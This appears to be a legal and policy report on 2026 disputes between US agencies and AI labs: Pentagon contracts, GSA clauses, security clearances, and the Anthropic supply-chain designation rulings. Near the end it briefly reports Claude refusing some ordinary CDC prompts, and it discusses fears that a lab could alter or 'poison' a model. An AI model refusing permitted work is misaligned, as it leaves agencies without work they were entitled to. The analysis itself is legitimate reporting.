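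The original surveillance clause was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied even that limit to existing legal authorities. The Decoder wrote that the phrase "all lawful purposes" left plenty of room for interpretation. It also reported a backlash that pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store.

On March 2 OpenAI and the department added stronger language to their contract. The military may not "intentionally" use OpenAI's system to spy on Americans in the United States, and the department accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking through commercially purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow the military to collect information about Americans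 while looking for something else, and Warren asked whether the contracts permit this.

The March wording is hard to reconcile with the government's position that no vendor may restrict a lawful use. If the government may legally buy Americans' location data, as Amodei wrote, the department accepted a limit on a lawful activity from OpenAI within days of excluding Anthropic for insisting on one. Officials could reply that they gave up nothing, since, according to OpenAI, the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. But then the department would also have given up very little by accepting Anthropic's surveillance limit, apart from the principle.

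Google's terms come from a report by The Information that Reuters relayed but could not verify. According to that report, the parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The report also says the agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed that there was a deal and that Google said it had amended its existing contract.

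### Whether these safeguards bind the government

A promise in a signed contract binds the government, but a lab may struggle to enforce it. The lab first has to learn of the violation, and it may see very little on a classified network. Even then, courts generally award money when the government breaks a contract and rarely order it to stop. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government breached it.

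The phrase "should not be used" in Google's reported agreement reads as a shared expectation, which is weaker than a promise. A judge would have to weigh it against the sentence that denies Google a veto, and the government would probably win. The human-oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the agreement would allow mass surveillance with proper human supervision.

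OpenAI relies more on engineering. It runs its models on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. If that discretion is real, OpenAI can block even lawful requests, which gives it more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude on military systems. Google, by contrast, reportedly has to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

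The technical safeguards have gaps too. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons need a model running on the device, but a drone with a working data link could take its targets from a distant server. The filters also depend on the contract, because a buyer that can leave for a competitor can ask for looser filters as a condition of staying. The company will then have to decide again whether the business is worth loosening them.

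It is hard to tell how much the government's pressure on Anthropic influenced the other labs. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. Google signed two months after seeing what happened to Anthropic, despite protests from its own researchers, but it may simply have wanted the work. Warren also quoted a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the May agreements with other labs would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. Each lab that signs makes the next refusal look more unusual, and makes the lab that refuses easier for the department to replace.

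### Civilian contracts

The General Services Administration nearly adopted the Pentagon's rule for civilian agencies. Its first draft clause, from February 2026, would have gone into every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). The draft gave the government a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred systems from refusing to produce output because of the contractor's discretionary policies. This ban went further than the Pentagon's phrase in that it could affect how a company trains its model, not just what its usage policy lets customers do.

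GSA then retreated in its June draft, which covered only large language models and dropped the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also required an agency to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. That helps a company protect its record, but an agency that simply wants to end the contract can usually terminate for convenience.

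Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which let it use the new language before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, as Will reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

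The companies may have done better with GSA partly because of how each agency negotiated. GSA published its drafts and heard from many sellers at once, including through their trade groups. The Pentagon dealt with each lab separately and in private, so it could cite one company's agreement to press another that refused.

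## Security clearances and authorizations that can be withdrawn

A lab needs a facility clearance from the government to do classified work, and officials grant or revoke clearances separately from any contract. They can act quickly, and courts seldom question their reasons. But a lab that lost its clearance would keep nearly all of its business. No frontier lab is publicly known to have had a clearance revoked, so it is unclear how much a company would concede to the government to keep one.

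### What a lab needs for secret work

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may handle classified information. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that a job requires access to such information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then reviews the company's ownership, managers and business conduct. The senior executive in charge and the security officer must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's.

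Other employees who will see classified material need personal clearances, and only US citizens can get them. Foreign specialists sometimes receive limited access, but never to Top Secret information. Labs recruit worldwide, so some of the researchers who know a model best may never learn how the military uses it.

The computers that run the model also need approval. GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which sets security standards for cloud services. The Pentagon has its own scale, called Impact Levels.

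| Authorization | What it covers |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The government's most sensitive unclassified data |
| Impact Level 4 | Military information that is unclassified but restricted |
| Impact Level 5 | More sensitive restricted information and unclassified national security systems |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret systems require separate approval. In June 2025, a person familiar with Claude Gov said it could run in Top Secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

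Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's two limits on military use were in force throughout, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California took as a sign that the Pentagon hadn't seen them as a security risk. The government could fairly answer that clearance vetting examines ownership, people and the handling of secrets, so passing it doesn't mean anyone approved of the usage policy. But it is still awkward for the government to call a company untrustworthy soon after trusting it with Top Secret information.

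The cloud authorizations also depended on Amazon, because they covered Claude as offered through the Bedrock service in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). CDO Magazine's *AWS Secures Clearance for Claude and Llama AI Models in GovCloud* (2025) reported that Amazon had received them for both Claude and Meta's Llama models. Officials who wanted Claude out of government systems could therefore press Amazon to remove just that model. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but it also has a great deal of federal business to protect.

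### Foreign investors

A company that wants a clearance must report its foreign ties, including any foreign shareholder with 5 percent or more of a class of its shares. Officials then assess whether a foreign owner could use its position to get classified information or disrupt classified work, even if it has never tried. If a minority investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information is usually enough. If the investor has a board seat, the company needs a formal security agreement with the government. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans.

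Labs raise so much money that the rules on foreign ownership can easily matter to them. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reported at the end of 2025 that it owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. A stake of that size doesn't rule out a clearance, but officials have wide discretion over what safeguards to demand. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centers might have to limit the rights it offers a foreign investor in order to keep its clearance. The government could then influence how the lab finances itself, which has little to do with how the military uses its models.

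### How officials withdraw permission

If a cleared company has a serious security problem, or a foreign owner whose influence it hasn't dealt with, the security agency can invalidate its clearance. The company then can't bid on new classified contracts or receive new classified material until it fixes the problem, though it can often finish current work. The agency can also revoke the clearance altogether, but it reserves this for companies that can't or won't protect secrets.

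A dispute over usage limits isn't a recognized ground for either step, so an official who wanted to use a clearance against a lab would have to present the dispute as a doubt about the company's integrity. Agencies can also take a quieter route by ending the company's classified work. A company keeps its clearance only while it has such work to do, so the security agency can then close the clearance as unnecessary without finding any fault with the company.

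Officials normally tell a company what is wrong and let it correct the problem, but the company has no right to the kind of hearing its employees can request. When officials want to revoke a contractor employee's personal clearance, they normally send written reasons based on 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debts and drug use. The employee can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal. Officials can suspend the person's access in the meantime, and an agency head can withhold parts of this process by certifying that providing them would harm national security.

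A company's clearance depends on the personal clearances of the people in charge. If officials revoked the personal clearance of the executive responsible for a lab's classified work, the lab would have to put someone else in charge of that work or risk losing its own clearance. Some companies reduce this risk by keeping classified work in a subsidiary with separate managers.

Agencies can refuse or withdraw approval for software more easily. On February 28, 2026, the day after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed the denial among the steps agencies took to carry out the order, and nothing in its account suggests the commission had found a security flaw.

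### Why courts rarely intervene

Judges mostly leave clearance decisions alone because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base, a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then fired him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, but the Supreme Court held that the board had no authority to decide whether the denial was justified. It reasoned that the president controls access to secrets as commander in chief, and that outsiders are poorly placed to predict who can be trusted. No one has a right to a clearance, and Congress would have to specifically authorize outside review.

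The court decided that case under a statute, however, and lawyers still argue about whether the same deference defeats constitutional claims. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the executive's discretion warrants "judicial deference, not immunity". The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) treated that guidance as binding in the case of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer whose clearance President Trump had revoked. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Amir Ali reasoned that a court may not second-guess a prediction about whether Zaid would protect secrets, but may ask whether the government denied him a fair process or punished him for representing his clients.

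The government relies on a newer decision by the same appeals court, *Lee v. Garland* (2024). Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer, lost his clearance after polygraph examinations, and then his job. The courts rejected his suit, which alleged discrimination and constitutional violations. Government lawyers read the ruling broadly. In May 2026 one of them told the appeals court that judges couldn't review a revocation even if the president's reason was someone's religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*.

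Other appeals courts have read *Egan* more narrowly. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who blamed retaliation for a stalled clearance, but it held that *Egan* limits what judges may review and doesn't remove their jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has held that *Egan* doesn't shield every decision about a security-sensitive job. The law firm Pillsbury notes that people may still be able to use disability law to challenge a finding that they are unfit for duty.

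Egan, Lee and Zaid were all individuals, but judges would probably defer just as much on a company's clearance, since the president's authority over secrets doesn't depend on who is seeking access to them. A lab's best argument might be about damage to its reputation. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court held that the Pentagon had deprived Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, of a protected interest by publicly listing it as a Chinese military company, because the listing both damaged the company's name and made it ineligible for some contracts. If officials revoked a lab's clearance while publicly calling the company disloyal, the lab could argue that it was owed notice and a chance to respond. Winning that argument would get the lab a fairer process but might not restore its clearance.

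### Revocation as punishment

In 2025 President Trump used clearances against people and organizations that had opposed him. On April 9, he ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term and had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs was an executive.

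SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, that it expected no material effect on its business, and that it would cooperate with the review. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he needed to take on the fight outside the company. The suspended clearances can't have mattered much to SentinelOne, but a company that sells security software may worry about what a hostile president will do next. The government never asked Krebs to resign, so it is hard to say whether the suspension worked as leverage or he was simply protecting his colleagues.

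On February 25, 2025, Trump told intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of Covington & Burling lawyers who had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him, according to a US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruling for another firm, WilmerHale. Trump then issued orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. These orders took away lawyers' clearances and barred them from government contracts, government jobs and federal buildings, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed a brief in the case. The orders also made federal contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported.

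Another firm, Paul Weiss, settled by agreeing to provide $40 million in legal services, and the administration withdrew its order, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium. The firm stood to lose more than its clearances, so the deal is weak evidence of what a clearance threat can achieve alone.

The other four firms sued. The first restraining orders for three of them left the clearance suspensions in place, perhaps because the suspensions seemed the hardest part to challenge. Four district judges eventually struck down the presidential orders, including the suspensions, as unconstitutional. Zaid, whom Trump had named along with 14 others in a March 2025 order, won a preliminary injunction that December. Judge Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for his work and denied him due process. The injunction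 blocked only the presidential order, so officials could still open an ordinary case against him.

The Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it would drop the law-firm appeals, then revived them. In the Zaid appeal, it argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over access to secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). The court heard both disputes on May 14. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) reports that Paul Clement, representing the firms, said the president had taken a "blunderbuss" approach in place of the usual 13-part analysis. One Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance after an exhaustive individual review on February 12, 2025, according to The Texas Lawbook. The order against the firm came about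 three weeks later.

The government still had its best chance of winning on the clearances. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that one of the three judges, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve that part of the dispute. A decision seemed likely within weeks, but in June the Knight Institute, a free speech group that supported Zaid, still listed his case as undecided.

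The administration kept revoking clearances after losing in the lower courts. In August 2026 it revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, President Biden's Air Force secretary, and accused him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies this. He hired Zaid and said he would sue, according to Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). Labs that appoint former officials as directors partly for their access to secrets risk losing that access in a similar way.

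These rulings offer a lab only limited comfort. The law firms won against sweeping orders whose punitive purpose was easy to see. If the security agency sent a lab a carefully worded letter about its foreign investors, a judge would find it much harder to tell whether the real reason was the lab's refusal to change a usage policy.

### What a lab would lose

If a lab lost its facility clearance, its employees would immediately lose access to classified material and it could no longer compete for classified contracts. It would keep its commercial customers and could still sell to agencies for unclassified work, unless the government took other steps. Revocation threatened Zaid's livelihood because his practice depended on access to secrets. Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government, so its direct loss would be minor. If it had to repeat its 18 months of vetting and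 lost the Pentagon agreement during that time, it would lose $150 million at the agreement's average yearly ceiling. That is less than the company took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

Other labs could lose more. Google sells cloud services directly to agencies, so losing its cloud authorizations would hurt it much more than losing access for one model. One of OpenAI's safeguards is having cleared engineers work alongside the military. If officials withdrew those engineers' clearances but kept using the model, OpenAI would lose some of its ability to see how the model was being used. Because a clearance covers a particular company or site, officials could in principle act against the part of SpaceX that develops Grok and leave the rocket business alone.

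A revocation could also frighten commercial customers, especially banks and hospitals that worry about security. The effect would depend on the reason officials gave, and probably on whether customers believed it.

The account of the dispute by the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives no indication that the government revoked Anthropic's facility clearance, even after designating the company a supply-chain risk. One likely reason is that revocation wouldn't have removed Claude from classified systems, because Anthropic only supplies the model and the Pentagon or a cleared contractor runs it. Revocation would also have hindered agencies that still wanted the company's help. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was moving away from Anthropic, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, according to news reports cited by the court.

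The threat to revoke a clearance is untested against a frontier lab. Delaying a clearance may be easier than revoking one, because delay requires no accusation and leaves little for a court to review. If vetting took 18 months for one lab and 30 for another that had annoyed the Pentagon, the second lab would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

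## Supply-chain risk designations and the Anthropic case

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems, even when another company sells them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in August, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. The Pentagon can therefore still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' military work, but it can't order those contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

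### Sections 3252 and 4713

Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 after senators warned in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to every executive agency.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretary of war and a few other officials | The head of any executive agency |
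| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Products | Technology for national security systems | Information technology generally |
| Internal review | Consultation with procurement officials and, under Pentagon rules, a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary | Joint recommendation by the agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
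| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | No separate exception | The agency can act first and give notice afterward |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under section 3252, the risk must be that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the likely culprits. In section 4713, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and used a looser verb, "manipulate".

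A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain military requests would be an odd example of an "adversary" committing sabotage, since it has told its customer what it is doing. But the supplier is certainly a "person", and one could say that it manipulates how its product works. This difference in wording explains much of why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other.

Both statutes require the official to find that no milder measure is reasonably available. For an AI model, a milder measure might be extra testing before each new version is used, or letting the contract expire. Under section 3252, the secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives the department considered and why they wouldn't work.

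Section 4713 covers more conduct but gives the company more opportunity to respond. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency head normally needs a joint recommendation that finds a "significant supply chain risk", and the agency must notify the company before acting. But if the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the company immediately and hear its objections later.

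### Why a designation reaches further than a cancelled contract

Unlike cancelling a contract, a supply-chain risk designation can stop a supplier from competing for later contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in their government work. According to the government, the section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from national security procurements "as a contractor or a subcontractor", and it had no end date.

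The Pentagon's regulations under section 3252 still limit which equipment is covered. They apply to equipment that a contract requires, or that a contractor uses to a significant extent in doing the work, but not to equipment the contractor acquires incidentally. A company that builds Claude into intelligence software for the Army would have to remove it, but its accountants could probably still use Claude to check invoices.

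Debarment, a standard way for the government to ban a company from contracting, requires notice and a chance to contest the facts. Four technology trade groups argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Pentagon had in effect debarred Anthropic without this process.

A designation is also more likely than a cancelled contract to put off commercial customers, because the military has publicly called the company a danger to national security.

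### From the president's post to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, after negotiations over the two usage limits had failed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period.

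A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

Agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. State Department staff exchanged instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week the Treasury dropped Claude, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to the company.

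The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterward. On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Michael approved a four-page memorandum about the risks of relying on Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' current and future defense contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, dates this order to March 6, but Lin dated it to March 5.

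Neither statute supports everything in the two posts. Section 3252 lets the secretary of war exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, but gives him no authority over what the Treasury buys. A civilian agency could exclude a supplier under section 4713, but only after its head made the findings. The agencies that dropped Claude didn't claim to have done this. They told the court in California that they were merely doing "internal IT housekeeping".

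Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis. Read literally, it would stop Amazon, a large government supplier, from offering Claude to its commercial customers. Just Security, a law and policy site, explained that Hegseth's statements went far beyond what the statute lets a secretary do. In March, the government's lawyers refused to agree to a court order against the ban and said the department would "take action as needed". They eventually conceded that the ban had no legal basis and argued that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote, but as of late August he still hadn't withdrawn it.

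A ban can frighten companies even if no court would enforce it. Lin pointed out that the department chooses its contractors, so it could quietly pass over any that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove why.

### How much harm the measures did

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company's annualized revenue was $14 billion in February, so a $3 billion loss, for example, would have been about a fifth of that.

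The government's actions had already begun to hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about them, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade groups reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

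The two courts described the harm to Anthropic very differently. Lin wrote that the measures threatened "to cripple" the company. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology site, and weighed that risk against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was considering the president's order and the contractor ban, while the D.C. Circuit was considering only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But Anthropic had told the appeals court, too, that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

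Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. The government then removed the labels and allowed its employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The full set of measures was therefore in force for less than a month, and the effect of keeping it in place for a year is unknown.

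But no court has suspended the designation under section 4713, and Anthropic kept growing fast despite it. Exclusion from Pentagon work alone evidently doesn't cripple a lab with strong commercial demand, though it may still have cost Anthropic some sales.

The exclusion could matter more now that the D.C. Circuit has upheld it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law doesn't require this, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it wasn't used in any defense project.

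### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on August 27 without a trial, because the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Anthropic won four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

Anthropic won its First Amendment retaliation claim by showing that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government didn't dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly.

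Lin didn't believe this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and no one in the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael then complained in his memorandum about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also stressed that the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

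The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hegseth had privately told Anthropic on February 24 what he would do if it didn't agree by the afternoon of February 27. The designation would have been due at the same hour even if Amodei had refused by email and published nothing. Lin has better evidence in what officials wrote. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which is unusual language for a finding about software security.

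Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. An official's insult creates this right only if the company also loses some legal benefit, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. A hearing might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memorandum rested partly on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company can't access a model once the military has installed it. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping notice and a chance to respond, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

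Anthropic also won on statutory authority. Lin found that no law supported the contractor ban and that section 3252 didn't fit the company's conduct. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon had also failed to follow required procedures. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures weren't available, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the law requires. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the department hadn't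 changed the rule.

Lin also found the designation arbitrary because officials produced the factual case for it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered it, and because their explanation later shifted. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were warning that Anthropic might "poison" a new model. Michael had also told Amodei the day after the designation that they were close to a deal, which Lin took as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

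On the fourth successful claim, Lin held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, had acted without legal authority when they carried out the president's order to cut off Anthropic. The claim failed against agencies such as NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had taken only interim steps.

Anthropic lost its argument that the president had no power to issue the order. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and Lin found that the company had done too little to show that he lacked any constitutional authority. This leaves some room for a future president to tell agencies to avoid a supplier, as long as the order isn't retaliation and agencies follow proper procedures.

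Lin said she would issue the permanent injunction in a separate order and refused the government's request to put it on hold for a week. She did not require anyone to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, seemed doubtful about Anthropic's case from the start. At the May 19 hearing, they questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas wrote the September 25 majority opinion, which Rao joined.

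Katsas read section 4713 to cover any supplier that may manipulate its product to deny the government some of the product's functions. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Anthropic had argued that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Katsas answered that the military will need new versions of the company's AI, and that Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves. He wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He had made the same point at the hearing, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

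Katsas and Rao were also concerned that Claude is opaque. Nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading its code, because the behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training. Testers learn how a model behaves mostly by trying prompts and looking at the answers. A model could pass every test and still refuse an order that no tester tried, so a buyer has to trust the maker to some extent.

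Michael had explained that he no longer trusted Anthropic because it had refused the contract term, it could change a model's guardrails and weights, and one of its executives had asked how a contractor had used Claude in an operation. Press reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding.

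In California, the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only distrust set Anthropic apart from its competitors, and that the Pentagon had no concrete reason to expect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight than Lin did to the secretary's judgment about whom to trust.

An ordinary refusal is more plausible than secret sabotage, which does seem far-fetched. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice. A company that thinks its model shouldn't spy on Americans might train the next version to refuse requests to do so, perhaps openly. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in avoiding such refusals,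 though it could also test the new version for them and decline to install it.

The judges had asked about milder measures at the hearing, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. Katsas accepted that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The majority's reasoning makes the requirement on milder measures rather easy to meet, because a total ban is almost always quicker than a careful one.

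Anthropic also objected that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had denied its request for reconsideration on June 3. The majority also held that the need for speed made a later hearing constitutionally sufficient. The urgency is a little hard to see, given that the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, but officials may have wanted to stop new installations at once.

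The courts disagreed most directly about speech. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term". The same panel had called the refusal the "impetus" for the determination in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

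Michael's memorandum supports both readings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company took the dispute to the press. But the refusal can't be the whole explanation if, as government lawyers told Lin, the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed.

### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, had told Anthropic's lawyer at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and considered the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On this reading, the word covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts by a supplier, and Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's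 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she argues the opposite, so the summary is wrong, probably because a "not" was left out.

The majority has a good textual argument against her. In 2018, Congress could have used the narrower definition in section 3252 but chose broader words, presumably on purpose. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, answers that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements suggest it had a different kind of threat in mind.

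Henderson's practical objection is stronger. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI controls the safety filters on the models it runs for the Pentagon, so on the majority's reading it would seem to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic does, and it is safe from designation mainly because the secretary trusts it.

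### What the Pentagon may do now

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, whose definition is narrower. Both rulings can therefore remain in effect, even though the judges disagreed about the government's motives.

| Action | May the Pentagon do it? |
|---|---|
| Keep Claude out of its own systems | Yes, under section 4713 |
| Make contractors keep Claude out of their work for the department | Yes, under section 4713 |
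| Choose other AI suppliers or lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic | Yes |
| Enforce the March designation under section 3252 | No |
| Forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | No |

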